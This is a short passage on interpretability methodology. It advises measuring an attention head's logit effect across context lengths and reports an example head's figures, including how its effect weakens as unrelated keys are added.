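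For a head in a later layer, it is safer to measure the effect in logits at several context lengths and to report what kind of text supplied the extra keys. A complete claim about the example head might be that it adds 3.9 to the answer's logit with 16 keys, that its target leads the strongest distractor by 6, and that its effect halved at about 430 keys in tests with up to 4,096 keys of unrelated text.
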